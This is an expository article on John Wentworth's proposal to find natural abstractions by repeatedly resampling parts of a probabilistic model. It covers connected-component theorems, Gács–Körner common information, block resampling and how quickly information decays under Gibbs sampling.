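# Finding abstractions by resampling: what information survives when each part of a system is repeatedly redrawn from the rest

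## What does it mean to look for abstractions by resampling?

An abstraction is a description of a system that keeps some information and discards the rest. Resampling is a proposed test for which information to keep. One starts with a probability model of a system with many parts, redraws the value of one part at random given the values of all the others, and repeats this many times with different parts. Most details of the original state disappear. The idea is that any information about the original state that survives must have been carried by several parts at once, since every part has lost its original value at some point. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, introduced this test in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) and proposed that the surviving information is what good high-level concepts are about.

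Wentworth began by asking what makes "pencil" a good concept, and answered that the world holds many pencils. Someone can learn from any of them that pencils usually have a graphite core inside wood, then use that to predict what the others contain. Similarly, any small patch of a gear is enough to estimate the gear's rotation speed, which predicts how every other patch moves. But nobody could reconstruct the velocity of one particular atom from a patch on the far side of the gear, as Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work.

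The proposal is part of a larger conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's project announcement, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), says roughly that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, and that these small summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. A wide variety of minds would learn approximately the same ones. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gives the example of a water bottle, a solid object whose position can be summarised by six numbers even though it contains something like a mole of particles. He also hopes that, if the hypothesis holds, researchers could find such concepts inside neural networks. Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that different minds converge on the same abstractions from the claim that redundant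 information is the right mathematical description of them. Resampling is an attempt to make the second claim exact. Wentworth told them that he was less confident in his particular formal definitions than in most of the rest.

### Some vocabulary, with three weather stations

Suppose three weather stations along a valley each report either wet or dry. The reports X₁, X₂ and X₃ are *random variables*, which are quantities with uncertain values to which a model assigns probabilities. Station 1 reports wet half the time. Station 2 agrees with station 1 on 90% of days, station 3 agrees with station 2 on 90% of days, and disagreements in the two pairs are independent. The *joint distribution* P[X] gives a probability to each of the eight possible combinations of reports. For example, wet-wet-wet has probability 0.405 and wet-dry-wet has probability 0.005.

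A *conditional distribution* gives the probabilities for one variable given the values of others. If stations 1 and 3 both report wet, station 2 reports wet with probability 0.81/0.82, about 0.988. If they disagree, the probability is one half.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a variable with finitely many values, it is H(X) = −Σ P[x] log₂ P[x], in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Each station also has one bit, but the three together have only 1.94 bits because their reports overlap. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), measures this overlap as the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is symmetric, and it is zero if and only if the two variables are independent. Stations 1 and 2 share 0.53 bits, while stations 1 and 3 share 0.32 bits.

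Stations 1 and 3 share information only because both are tied to station 2. In a graph with a point for each part and a line between parts that interact directly, the valley is 1–2–3. Once station 2's report is known, station 1's report adds nothing to a prediction of station 3's. Station 2 is therefore a *Markov blanket* between them, meaning a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side independent of those on the other. In the physical world, things interact directly only with what is nearby, and in the AXRP interview Wentworth pictures the blankets there as nested shells around an object. Anything that links the object to its distant surroundings has to pass through every shell.

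### The procedure

Take a system X = (X₁, …, X_n) with a known joint distribution P[X], and write X_rest for all the parts other than X_i.

1. Draw a starting state X⁰ from P[X].
2. Pick a part i at random. Discard its value and draw a new one from P[X_i | X_rest], using the current values of the other parts, which stay as they are. The result is X¹.
3. Repeat step 2, with a new random choice of part each time, until t redraws have produced Xᵗ.
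4. Ask how large I(X⁰; Xᵗ) is.

A *resampling step* is one pass through step 2. A *sweep* is a round of resampling steps that redraws every part once. The *surviving information* is the mutual information between X⁰ and Xᵗ after many steps.

A resampling step does not change the distribution of the system. The other parts already follow P, and the new value is drawn from the correct conditional distribution given those parts, so the whole state still follows P. Xᵗ by itself is therefore as typical a state as X⁰ was, however large t is. The question is whether Xᵗ still depends on X⁰.

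The starting state also has to be random. *Tail-Sensitive KL and Rényi Convergence of Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on sampling algorithms, notes that if a chain's starting point is fixed, every later state has zero mutual information with it. There is no uncertainty about the start for later states to reduce.

For variables with finitely many values, it is easy to work out exactly what the first step destroys. The new value of X_i depends on the old state only through X_rest, so X¹ contains X_rest and, beyond that, only fresh randomness. Hence I(X⁰; X¹) = H(X_rest), and the loss is

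H(X⁰) − H(X_rest) = H(X_i | X_rest).

This is the uncertainty about part i that remains when all the other parts are known, or the information that only part i held. Redrawing station 2 loses 0.26 of the original 1.94 bits. If the other parts had determined X_i completely, the step would have lost nothing. Later losses are harder to account for, since the parts that serve as a record have by then been redrawn themselves. The total still cannot rise, by the *data processing inequality*, because random steps that don't depend further on the starting state cannot add information about it.

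### Genomes and gears

Wentworth's first illustration uses the genomes of many randomly chosen people. We throw away one genome and draw a replacement based on the others. At most positions the others are all the same, so the replacement should match them there. At the few positions where they differ, if 10% of them carry a certain mutation, the replacement will carry it with a probability of about 10%, provided there are enough genomes to outweigh the model's prior assumptions. We then repeat the process with another genome, and so on.

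After many rounds, nobody can tell from the current collection which of the original people had the mutation, but the common sequence is still there. For a long time, the collection also keeps a rough record of how frequent the mutation originally was, because redrawing one of the N genomes can change the mutation's frequency by at most 1/N.

A commenter on the post asked which probability distribution the example assumes. If the model already contains the exact frequency of every variant in the human population, two unrelated people's genomes are independent draws, so neither gives any information about the other and one sweep of resampling erases everything. The example works only if the model is also uncertain about what human genomes are like in general. Each genome is then evidence about the population, and through it about every other genome. Resampling therefore preserves only information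 that was not already built into the model.

In the gear example, each part is a patch a few nanometres across with a hundred or so atoms, and X_i lists the approximate positions and velocities of the atoms in patch i. Averaging the atoms' rotational velocities about the gear's centre gives a reasonably precise estimate of the whole gear's rotation speed. If one patch is discarded, the others still give a close estimate of that speed, so the redrawn patch will turn at that speed too, but its individual atoms will jostle differently. Redrawing patches across the gear in this way erases the original jostling but hardly changes the rotation speed.

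The redundancy here is limited in range. Wentworth says in the AXRP interview that the information about a gear's rotation is local to the gear. Something outside the gearbox may contain no information about that rotation.

### Gibbs sampling with the opposite aim

The procedure is, almost step for step, an old algorithm from statistics. Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, treated the grey levels of an image's pixels like the states of atoms in a lattice, and the method of redrawing one variable at a time from its conditional distribution became known as Gibbs sampling. Mathematicians who study magnets use the same step under the name of Glauber dynamics. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, each site of a grid has a spin of +1 or −1 and neighbouring spins tend to line up. Levin, in *Glauber Dynamics for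 Ising Model I*, gives the rule: choose a site at random and set its spin to +1 with probability

e^(βS) / (e^(βS) + e^(−βS)),

where S is the sum of the neighbouring spins and β sets how strongly they align. Only the neighbours enter the formula, because they are the site's Markov blanket. In a belief network, where arrows lead from each variable to those that depend on it directly, the blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents, as Harvey and Neal (2013) explain in *Inference for Belief Networks Using Coupling From the Past*. A resampling step is therefore cheap even in a very large model.

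Chan, Lang and Jenner note that textbook Gibbs sampling usually runs through the variables in a fixed order, whereas Wentworth picks the next one at random. Either way, each step preserves P.

The larger difference is in purpose. A statistician runs a Gibbs sampler because P is too complicated to draw from directly, and wants states that do not depend on the arbitrary starting point, so the early part of the run is discarded as "burn-in". For the statistician, a short *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the distribution of the state hardly depends on the start, is desirable. Liang, Mitra and Wibisono (2024), in *On Independent Samples Along the Langevin Diffusion and the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, study the quantity in step 4 for two other sampling methods. They define the "independence time" of a chain as the time until its state is approximately independent of an earlier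 one, and they look for conditions under which I(X⁰; Xᵗ) falls to zero quickly. Wentworth is interested in whatever makes it fall slowly, and he treats a long mixing time as a clue because redundant information is one cause of it.

The link to Gibbs sampling is useful because statisticians have run such samplers on large models for decades and have plenty of experience with how they behave. Wentworth openly relies on that experience where his own proofs are only sketches.

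### An operation on a model

The person doing the analysis has a probability distribution over the possible states of a gear, deletes an entry in a description of one state, and draws a new value for it from that distribution. The physical gear does not change between X⁰ and X¹, and t counts redraws instead of seconds.

The mathematics takes the distribution P[X], and the division of the system into parts, as given. A reader's comment under Wentworth's post raises a problem with where the distribution comes from. If the universe contains no real randomness, the probabilities must come from somebody's state of knowledge, and people who know different things might then get different surviving information from the same gear. That would conflict with the hope that abstractions are natural. In reply to another comment, Wentworth describes the underlying distribution as a "God's eye" model, and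 expects that the natural abstractions are all that an agent inside it could usefully measure. This settles which distribution the theory uses, but doesn't explain how an agent with a much cruder model would arrive at the same answer.

### Why nothing should survive for ever

Even with the model settled, resampling can erase all information about the starting state in the limit. Suppose that the system has finitely many parts, that each part has finitely many possible values, and that every combination of values has a probability above zero. Then resampling can lead from any state to any other by changing one part at a time, since each change has some chance of happening. *Temporal Reasoning with Probabilities* (2013) gives this kind of reachability as the condition for Gibbs sampling to converge. An exact equality between separate parts would violate it. When the condition holds, the distribution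 of Xᵗ approaches P from every starting state, and Harvey and Neal give the eventual error as a·e^(−t/c), where a and c are constants of the particular chain.

Liang and colleagues write the mutual information I(X⁰; Xᵗ) as an average over starting states of the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the distribution of Xᵗ given that start and the overall distribution of Xᵗ, which here is P. As t grows, each of these divergences shrinks to zero, and since there are only finitely many of them, I(X⁰; Xᵗ) → 0.

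In the weather station example, the information disappears quickly. If each sweep redraws station 2, then station 1, then station 3, the original 1.94 bits fall to 0.74 after one sweep, 0.39 after two, and less than 0.01 after ten.

A real gear also has a finite number of patches. If their states are rounded to finitely many values and every combination has some minute probability, the same argument applies to it. Wentworth acknowledges this, but responds that the time needed to erase the information often grows exponentially with the number of variables, so in practice a large model retains a great deal of information over any number of steps that anyone could run. His theorems use infinitely large systems. But if t really goes to infinity in a finite system, the procedure erases information about both the gear's rotation speed and the jostling of its atoms, so it does not separate the two.

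## What exactly survives for ever in a finite system?

An exact equality between separate parts can protect information from resampling for ever. Wentworth's simplest example has two parts, a fair coin flip and a piece of paper on which someone has recorded the result as H or T. If the paper reads H, the coin must have come up heads, so redrawing the coin given the paper gives heads again. Redrawing the paper given the coin then gives H again. Each part stores the bit while the other is redrawn, so I(X⁰; Xᵗ) is one bit for every t.

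The earlier argument for total loss does not apply here, because two of the four combinations (heads with T, tails with H) have probability zero. If the person writing makes mistakes, however rarely, all four are possible and no information survives in the limit.

### The component theorem

In a finite system whose parts each have finitely many values, we call a state possible if its probability is above zero. We can draw a graph with a point for every possible state and a line between any two that differ in exactly one part. The graph splits into *connected components*, which are groups of states in which you can get from any state to any other along the lines, but not to any state outside the group. C(x) is a label for the component that contains x. The coin and its record have two possible states, which differ in both parts, so no line joins them and each is its own component.

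The theorem is that I(X⁰; Xᵗ) tends to H(C), the entropy of the component label. The proof has four steps.

1. *The chain never leaves its component.* A resampling step changes at most one part, and it only draws values that are possible given the others. The new state is therefore either the old one or one line away from it, so C(Xᵗ) = C(X⁰).
2. *The chain can reach every state in its component.* Suppose a line connects x to y, and they differ in part i. A step from x picks part i with probability 1/n and then draws y's value for it with some positive probability. Any walk along the lines is a finite series of such steps.
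3. *The chain forgets where in the component it started.* A step can also leave the state as it was, which rules out a chain that cycles through its states in a fixed rotation. The standard convergence theorem for finite Markov chains then gives the same limiting distribution from every start in the component. That limit is P[x | C], since resampling preserves P and moves no probability between components.
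4. *The bits add up to H(C).* For a start in component c, each state in c ends up 1/P[c] times as probable as it is under P, and all other states have probability zero. The KL divergence from P therefore tends to log₂(1/P[c]). Averaged over starting states, this is Σ P[c] log₂(1/P[c]) = H(C).

The mutual information never drops below H(C) on the way, because X⁰ and Xᵗ both determine the label.

It remains to identify what kind of information the label carries. Call a function f of the state *conserved* if no resampling step ever changes its value. Two possible states that agree on everything except part i have a line between them, so a conserved f must take the same value on both. The other parts therefore determine f without any help from part i. Conversely, if the other parts determine f, redrawing part i cannot change it. So f is conserved if and only if, for every i, there is a function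 g_i with

f(X) = g_i(X_rest) with probability 1.

This is *all-but-one redundancy*, which means that the remaining parts still determine f after any single part is lost. The label C has this property, and every other quantity that has it is a function of C.

Chan, Lang and Jenner said it was unclear in what sense the resampling process converges. They suggested that a proper treatment should produce a summary that resampling leaves unchanged and from which one can compute every other such summary. In a finite system, the component label is such a summary. The state "after infinitely many steps" is a fresh draw from P, restricted to the component where the chain began.

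Statisticians reach the same result through geometry. *Extensions of the solidarity principle of the spectral gap for Gibbs samplers* (Mak and Hobert, 2026) treats a resampling step as an operation on functions of the state. Redrawing part i replaces a function f with its expected value after the redraw, which does not depend on part i. If the squared distance between two functions is their mean squared difference, this operation is an orthogonal projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point onto a plane. A point projected back and forth between two intersecting planes approaches their intersection. Von Neumann proved a theorem to this effect, and *Stochastic alternating projections* (Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste, 2010) uses it, along with a later theorem by Burkholder, to prove that Gibbs sampling converges.

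The intersection consists of the conserved functions, which are those that one can compute from the other parts whichever single part is left out. Mak and Hobert take the intersection to contain only constants, which is correct when there is a single component. The coin and its record are an exception, because the function that equals 1 for heads and 0 for tails can be computed from the coin alone and, with probability 1, from the paper alone.

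### Two parts: the common information of Gács and Körner

In a system with two parts, a conserved quantity must be computable from either part alone, so f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. Wentworth calls this a *deterministic constraint*. He presented it as the general form of whatever resampling conserves indefinitely.

Péter Gács and János Körner had arrived at the same object in 1973 while trying to define what two random variables have in common. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains that they chose the variable of highest entropy that one can compute from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Its entropy is the *Gács–Körner common information*. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) calls the variable the "maximum common function", and every other common function is a function of it.

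The Gács–Körner common information can be calculated by finding the connected components of a graph. *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) uses a "block graph" whose points are the nonzero cells of the joint probability table, with lines between cells in the same row or column. Such cells differ in one variable, so this is the graph in the component theorem. *Maximum Entropy Functions* (2016) gets the same components from a smaller graph, with one point for each value of each variable and a line between any two values that can occur together. So for two parts, the information that survives resampling for ever is exactly the Gács–Körner common information.

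Suppose two thermometers in a room each show cold, cool, warm or hot, and all four readings are equally common. The thermometers agree 90% of the time. When they disagree, one shows cold and the other cool, or one shows warm and the other hot, so they always agree on whether the temperature is in the lower or upper half of the scale. The probability table therefore has two blocks, and the graph has two components. The thermometers share 1.53 bits of mutual information. The one bit that identifies the half of the scale survives any amount of resampling, while the other 0.53 bits, about the exact reading within that half, are gradually lost.

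Gács and Körner also proved a harder result about two people who observe a long series of independent pairs, one seeing all the first members and the other all the second members. Without communicating, the two cannot extract the same random bits unless the joint probability table has a block structure. *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) gives a new proof. The result still holds if the two people accept a small chance of disagreeing, provided that this chance shrinks to zero as the series grows. Even strong correlation is not enough without blocks, so neighbouring weather stations in the valley have zero common information although they share 0.53 bits.

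### Why probabilities of zero carry the result

If every combination of values is possible, the graph has a single component, so H(C) = 0 and nothing survives. What survives depends only on which probabilities are zero, not on the sizes of the others. If the thermometers confuse cool with warm once in a billion readings, the two blocks merge and the surviving information falls from one bit to none. That bit might take a very long time to disappear, but the limit does not reflect how long.

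Zero probabilities matter only if they disconnect the graph of possible states. If two bits can be 00, 01 or 11 but never 10, the three possible states still form a single chain, so the zero makes no difference.

*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) applies the same condition to a rule of probabilistic reasoning that does not always hold. Under the rule, if X adds nothing to a prediction of a third variable A once Y is known, and Y adds nothing once X is known, then neither has anything to do with A. The rule fails when X is the coin, Y is the paper and A is a photograph of the coin, because both assumptions hold but X and Y are each related to A.

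The conclusion holds if the component graph is connected. Under the two assumptions, P[A | X] = P[A | X, Y] = P[A | Y] for every possible pair of values. The prediction of A is then the same for any two possible pairs that differ in only one variable, so it is constant throughout each component. If there is only one component, the prediction never changes and A is independent of the pair. The usual assumption that all probabilities are above zero is stronger than necessary.

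#### Parts that vary continuously

Many physical quantities vary continuously, so any exact value has probability zero and the graph argument no longer works as it stands. For systems with two parts, Berti, Pratelli and Rigo showed in *Trivial Intersection of σ-Fields and Gibbs Sampling* that a Gibbs sampler's long-run averages converge to the correct value, for every quantity that has an average, if and only if there is no event with probability strictly between zero and one whose occurrence can be determined from each part alone. This is the finite criterion stated more generally.

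In one of their examples, a point (x, y) lies in one of two squares that meet at a corner, one with both coordinates between 0 and ½ and the other with both between ½ and 1. Either coordinate shows which square the point is in, so that bit survives. If we extend the upper square to the left by any width, however small, the two regions share a range of x values. A redraw of y can then move the point from one region to the other, so the bit no longer survives.

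What survives also depends on the coordinates. If we describe the point in the original squares by x + y and x − y instead of x and y, redrawing the sum with the difference fixed can move the point between squares, and the bit disappears. Hobert, Robert and Goutis (1997), in *Connectedness conditions for the convergence of the Gibbs sampler*, showed that the sampler converges under every smooth change of coordinates only if the region of possible states is connected.

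Berti and colleagues also proved that when the two parts have a joint density, anything conserved takes at most countably many values. A short argument gives the same result for any number of parts. Suppose f is conserved and one sweep starts from a typical state x. Every part gets a new value drawn from a density, so the new state has zero probability of landing in any set that has zero probability under P. But f still equals f(x) with certainty, so the set of states where f takes that value must have positive probability under P. Only countably many values can satisfy this.

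If the gear's rotation speed can vary continuously, and the finitely many patches have a joint density, then the speed cannot survive for ever. Only coarse, discrete facts can, such as which way the gear turns, and only if the possible states are suitably separated. For a continuously varying quantity to survive exactly, the patches would have to agree on it perfectly, like two identical copies of one number, and then they would have no joint density.

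### More than two parts

In a larger system, a deterministic constraint is an equality f(A) = g(B) that holds with probability 1 between two separate groups of parts, A and B. The shared value is guaranteed to survive, because redrawing one part affects at most one of the groups and the other still fixes the value. But with three or more parts, information can survive without any such constraint.

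Suppose a building has three smoke alarms. Half the time there is no smoke and all three are silent. The rest of the time there is smoke and at least two of them sound, which can happen in four equally likely ways. The silent state differs from every other possible state in at least two alarms, so it is a component by itself. The state with all three alarms sounding differs from each state with two sounding in only one alarm, so those four states form a second component. The one bit that survives is whether there is smoke.

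Any two alarms are enough to work out that bit, because if two are silent, so is the third. But dividing the alarms into two separate groups leaves at most one alarm in one of them, and a single silent alarm is compatible with both smoke and no smoke. So no division allows the bit to be worked out from each group alone, and a check of the possible combinations shows that the two groups have nothing else in common either. All-but-one redundancy is therefore the exact condition for survival. A deterministic constraint between separate groups is sufficient, but it is necessary only when there are two parts.

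### Does all-but-one redundancy deserve the name?

Wentworth's original intuition was that good abstractions show up in many different places. All-but-one redundancy can fall a long way short of this.

Suppose that parts 1 and 2 of a thousand-part system are identical fair bits, and that this shared bit and the other 998 parts are all mutually independent. Resampling one part at a time then preserves the shared bit for ever, since each copy restores the other, and preserves nothing else. Yet the bit is a purely local detail that happens to exist twice. The other 998 parts carry no information about it, and knowing it does not help to predict any of them. Chan, Lang and Jenner give an extreme example, a system in which every variable appears exactly twice. Everything in it counts as redundant, and resampling preserves the whole state.

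All the information survives in a parity system. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and set X₃ so that the number of ones is even. The possible states are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two parts determine the third, so redrawing a part from the other two never changes it. In the graph, no lines join the four states, because any two of them differ in two parts. Each state is therefore its own component, with probability 1/4, and the system keeps both of its two bits.

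But these bits are pairwise independent, so knowing X₁ leaves X₂ as uncertain as before. Unlike with pencils, one cannot learn a fact about the system from one part and use it to predict another. Information survives here only because of a rule that involves all three parts together.

A longer version, with a thousand bits and the same rule, also shows that what survives can be much larger than a small summary. In that case 999 bits survive, even though any 999 of the parts are completely independent. Wentworth conceded a related point in his response to the 2023 review. Based on intuitions from physics, he had for a while treated deterministic constraints as more or less implying a low-dimensional summary, but in hindsight he thought this was arguably not true in general.

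### Redrawing several parts together

Wentworth dealt with tightly coupled pairs by letting the process redraw small sets of variables at once. Chan, Lang and Jenner had already suggested resampling several variables at a time, because the information of interest should be present in many variables, not just two.

Both examples then lose their information, as one would want. If a step discards both copies of the identical pair, nothing else in the system holds their value, so the replacement is a new coin flip. In the three-bit parity system, suppose the state is 000 and a step discards parts 2 and 3. Part 1 is still 0, so the new values are 00 or 11 with equal probability, and the state can change to 011. Redrawing other pairs connects the remaining states, so all the states merge into one component and both bits disappear. The smoke alarms lose their bit in the same way, although three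 alarms that always agreed would keep it.

The general rule follows from the same proof. Suppose each step redraws a block of k parts together, given the other n − k, and every block of k parts has some chance of being chosen. Link any two possible states that differ in at most k parts, so that each component is a group of states connected by chains of links. The surviving information is the entropy of the label saying which component the state is in, and a quantity is conserved if and only if any n − k parts determine it. Equivalently, any two possible states with different values of the quantity must differ in at least k + 1 parts. Engineers use the same condition to design codes that let a receiver recover a message when any k of its symbols are missing.

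Larger blocks only add lines to the graph, so the surviving information never increases as k grows. At k = 1 the condition is all-but-one redundancy. At k = n − 1 it is *any-one redundancy*, which requires each part alone to determine the quantity. The two conditions are the same for a system of two parts, such as the coin and its record, but in a large system any-one redundancy is much stricter.

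Any-one redundancy is often too strict a requirement. For example, a single roll of a biased die gives little information about the bias. *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, which belongs to a later version of the theory, suggests grouping the parts into a few chunks. With 1,000 rolls, the first 500 and the last 500 each give roughly the same estimate of the bias. But this redundancy is only approximate. If every sequence of rolls is possible, the graph still has one component however the rolls are grouped, so no information survives exactly.

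The rule does not determine the block size k. Blocks of two remove coincidental pairs but preserve coincidental triplets. Very large blocks remove anything with fewer copies than the block has parts, even if people would find it a useful concept. Chan, Lang and Jenner listed finding a principled way to choose k as an open problem.

Wentworth also wanted to use blocks to solve another problem, which is that the result depends on how one divides the system into variables. He argued that the local structure of the universe strongly favours certain divisions into patches, and that redrawing small sets of variables together would make the remaining choices about how to describe each patch harmless. One of the review's authors doubted this, and replied that a change of description can still affect what is redundant even when it involves fewer variables than the block size.

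A small example supports the objection. Suppose four parts all hold the same bit and the process redraws blocks of three. One copy always remains, so the bit survives. The first two parts can instead be described by the value of the first and whether the two agree. They always agree, so the second entry is constant and only three copies of the bit are left. Redrawing a block of three can erase them all at once. The new description changes only two parts and loses no information about the system, but the bit no longer survives.

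## How fast is everything else lost?

Most records contain occasional errors and most measurements are noisy, so few systems have the exact equalities that preserve information forever. In all other finite systems the information eventually disappears, but this can take anything from a few steps to longer than any computer could run. Three exactly solvable models show what determines how long it takes.

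### A coin and an unreliable record

Suppose the person who writes down the coin flip gets it wrong 10% of the time. We redraw the coin given the paper, then the paper given the coin, and so on. Each redraw copies the other part's value with a 10% chance of error. If heads and H count as +1 and tails and T as −1, each redraw multiplies the correlation with the original record by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After t redraws the correlation is 0.8ᵗ.

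Two fair bits with correlation r have mutual information 1 − h((1 − r)/2), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. When r is small, this is about 0.72r². The newest value therefore shares 0.53 bits with the original record after one step, 0.008 after ten, and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ after a hundred. The whole state loses this information one step later because it also contains the previous value, so I(X⁰; Xᵗ) is 1 bit after the first step and 0.53 after the second.

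*Abstractions as Redundant Information* reaches the same conclusion with a rougher estimate. It puts the chance of losing the original value at about 20% per round, 10% for each part, so almost nothing is left after 100 rounds. The exact chance that the bit has flipped after two redraws is 18%. If we pick the part at random instead of alternating, about half of the steps redraw the same part as the step before. Those steps lose no more information, so the average factor per step is 0.9.

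The time also depends on the error rate. If the record is wrong once in a billion times, the correlation takes about 500 million redraws to fall to 1/e, or about 37%.

### A stick of unknown length

Wentworth's second example is a stick of length L, measured n times with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The length is itself one of the parts, so a sweep redraws L given the measurements and then redraws every measurement given L.

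The new L is about σ/√n away from the average of the old measurements, and the new average is about σ/√n away from the new L, so the average moves by about σ√(2/n) in one sweep. These moves are random and partly cancel, so T sweeps move it by about σ√(2T/n). With 100 measurements, the average moves by about 0.14σ in one sweep and takes about 50 sweeps to move by σ.

The error in any one measurement disappears much faster. As soon as we redraw the measurement, it has a new error that is independent of the old one. The old error remains only as a 1/n share of the average from which we drew the new L.

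Wentworth assumed a flat prior for simplicity, meaning that every length was equally plausible before the measurements. But then the surviving information has no finite value, because there was no limit to the initial uncertainty about L. A normal prior with standard deviation s avoids this. If we measure lengths from the prior mean, the expected value of the new L is the old one multiplied by

ns² / (ns² + σ²),

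which is also the correlation between the two. If the prior is as wide as the noise and n = 100, this is 100/101. Two normal variables with correlation r share −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits, so the current length and the original one share 2.8 bits after one sweep, 1.2 after ten, 0.11 after 100 and 0.00003 after 500.

According to the formula, the length lasts for about ns²/σ² sweeps. A prior ten times as wide makes it last a hundred times as long, with the same stick and the same measurements. The survival time therefore depends on the prior as well as on the number of copies.

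Wentworth noted that the order of the limits matters in this example. The length is lost if the number of sweeps is much larger than n, but it hardly changes if n is much larger than the number of sweeps. He was looking for information that takes a long time to disappear, so he counted the length as the abstraction when n is large.

### One bit with many noisy copies

Suppose a system consists of a fair bit and n copies of it, and each copy is independently wrong with probability 10%. A sweep redraws the copies given the bit, then redraws the bit given the copies.

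The bit is likely to flip only if about half of the copies are wrong at once. If exactly half are wrong, the new bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the correct copies outnumber the wrong ones by just two, the odds are 81 to 1 against a flip. The probability of an even split is the number of ways to choose half of the copies, roughly 2ⁿ, times (0.1 × 0.9)^(n/2). This gives (2 × 0.3)ⁿ = 0.6ⁿ, apart from a factor of order √n.

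Summed over all possible splits, the chance of a flip per sweep is 18% with one copy, 0.1% with ten and 4 × 10⁻²⁴ with a hundred. The table shows how many sweeps it takes for the correlation with the original value to fall to 1/e, for the bit and for the stick (with a prior as wide as the noise).

| Copies or measurements | Length of the stick | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 480 |
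| 20 | 20.5 | 108,000 |
| 100 | 100.5 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

A redundant bit can thus outlast a redundant length by an exponential factor. The length can drift a long way through small changes, none of which is improbable. The bit has no intermediate values, so it can change only when the copies are in a very improbable state. The bit lasts longer because of this barrier, and a continuous quantity can have one too. If a stick is either about one metre or about two metres long, resampling will soon blur its exact length but will take exponentially long to erase which of the two it is.

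If each patch of a gear gives an independent, noisy estimate of the rotation speed, the speed likewise lasts for a number of sweeps proportional to the number of patches. The direction of rotation can last exponentially longer, but only if the model makes speeds near zero very improbable.

Wentworth's remark that information in large models often takes exponentially long to disappear therefore holds for the bit but not for the stick's length. Both are eventually lost, so saying that information "survives" means little without a stated time. With n = 100, the bit and much of the length remain after ten sweeps, but only the bit remains after ten thousand. Something similar happens in a model of a magnet on a square grid at low temperature. *Information Storage in the Stochastic Ising Model* (2018) proves that, after long enough, at most one bit about the starting state remains, namely whether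 most spins pointed up or down.

### Correlations and the spectral gap

Most systems are too complicated to solve exactly, but one general bound on how long information can last uses the *spectral gap*. The gap is 1 minus the largest possible correlation between the value of a function of the state before a resampling step and its value afterwards. Over t steps, no function can keep a correlation above (1 − gap)ᵗ, and in a finite system some function attains this. If a system conserves something exactly, its gap is zero. The coin with the unreliable record has a gap of 0.1 when we randomly pick which part to resample.

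*Entropy contraction of the Gibbs sampler under log-concavity* (Ascolani, Lavenant and Zanella, 2024) gives a formula for the gap when all the parts have a joint normal distribution. For the stick with 100 measurements, and so 101 parts, the gap is about 1/20,350. The correlation therefore takes around 20,350 random steps to fall to 1/e, the same number of redraws as 201 sweeps. Ordered sweeps need only half as many redraws, so for this stick a fixed order erases the length faster than a random one. Ascolani and colleagues expect a fixed order to do worse than a random one in the worst case, although they know of no proof.

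They also show that the gap is at most 1/n in a system with n parts, and that it equals 1/n only if the parts are independent. The gap can't be larger because each part keeps its original value until it is picked, and after n random steps the chance that a given part has not been picked is about 1/e.

Turning a bound on correlations into a bound on information is harder. *Characterizing Dependence of Samples along the Langevin Dynamics and Algorithms* (Liang, Mitra and Wibisono, 2024), a later version of their paper on independence times, points out that mutual information is the stronger measure. When mutual information is small, covariances are small too, so information cannot disappear faster than the most persistent correlation. But a huge number of weak correlations may together carry a lot of information.

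For a finite system with N possible states, a standard calculation gives

I(X⁰; Xᵗ) ≤ log₂(1 + (N − 1)(1 − gap)^(2t)).

The factor N − 1 covers the case where every independent kind of correlation decays as slowly as the slowest one. With n binary parts, N can be 2ⁿ, so even with the largest possible gap, 1/n, the bound becomes small only after about 0.35n² steps. But for n independent coins, the information disappears after on the order of n log n steps.

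### Entropy contraction

A sharper method tracks the KL divergence directly. Suppose the state has a distribution Q other than P. One resampling step brings Q closer to P. Let η be the largest value, over all Q, of the KL divergence from P after the step divided by the KL divergence before it. The data processing inequality implies that η is at most 1. If η is less than 1, the chain satisfies a *strong data processing inequality*.

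We know that I(X⁰; Xᵗ) is an average of KL divergences over starting states. Each of these shrinks by at least the factor η at every step, and therefore

I(X⁰; Xᵗ) ≤ ηᵗ⁻ˢ I(X⁰; Xˢ) for any earlier time s.

Liang and colleagues prove a version for general Markov chains. The distribution of the state in such a chain usually changes from step to step, so one needs a separate coefficient for each distribution along the way. They find obtaining these coefficients considerably harder than bounding the mixing time. Wentworth's procedure needs only one η because it starts from P and each resampling step preserves P.

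Results about mixing times can also bound how much information survives. *Tail-Sensitive KL and Rényi Convergence of Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* uses the fact that if the KL divergence is at most ε after τ steps from every starting state, then I(X⁰; X^τ) is also at most ε. The converse fails because mutual information is an average over starting states, so a few rare states could take much longer to mix without adding much to it.

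#### What a single step removes

For any part i, the KL divergence between Q and P is the sum of two terms. The first is the divergence between their distributions over all the other parts, and the second is the divergence between their conditional distributions of part i given the others, averaged over Q. Redrawing part i sets the second term to zero and leaves the first unchanged, so a random step reduces the divergence in expectation by at least the average of the n conditional terms.

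In some systems, such as the three-bit parity system, all of these terms are zero even though Q is far from P. If the state is certain to be 000, the KL divergence from P is two bits, and it stays at two bits because no single redraw can change the state.

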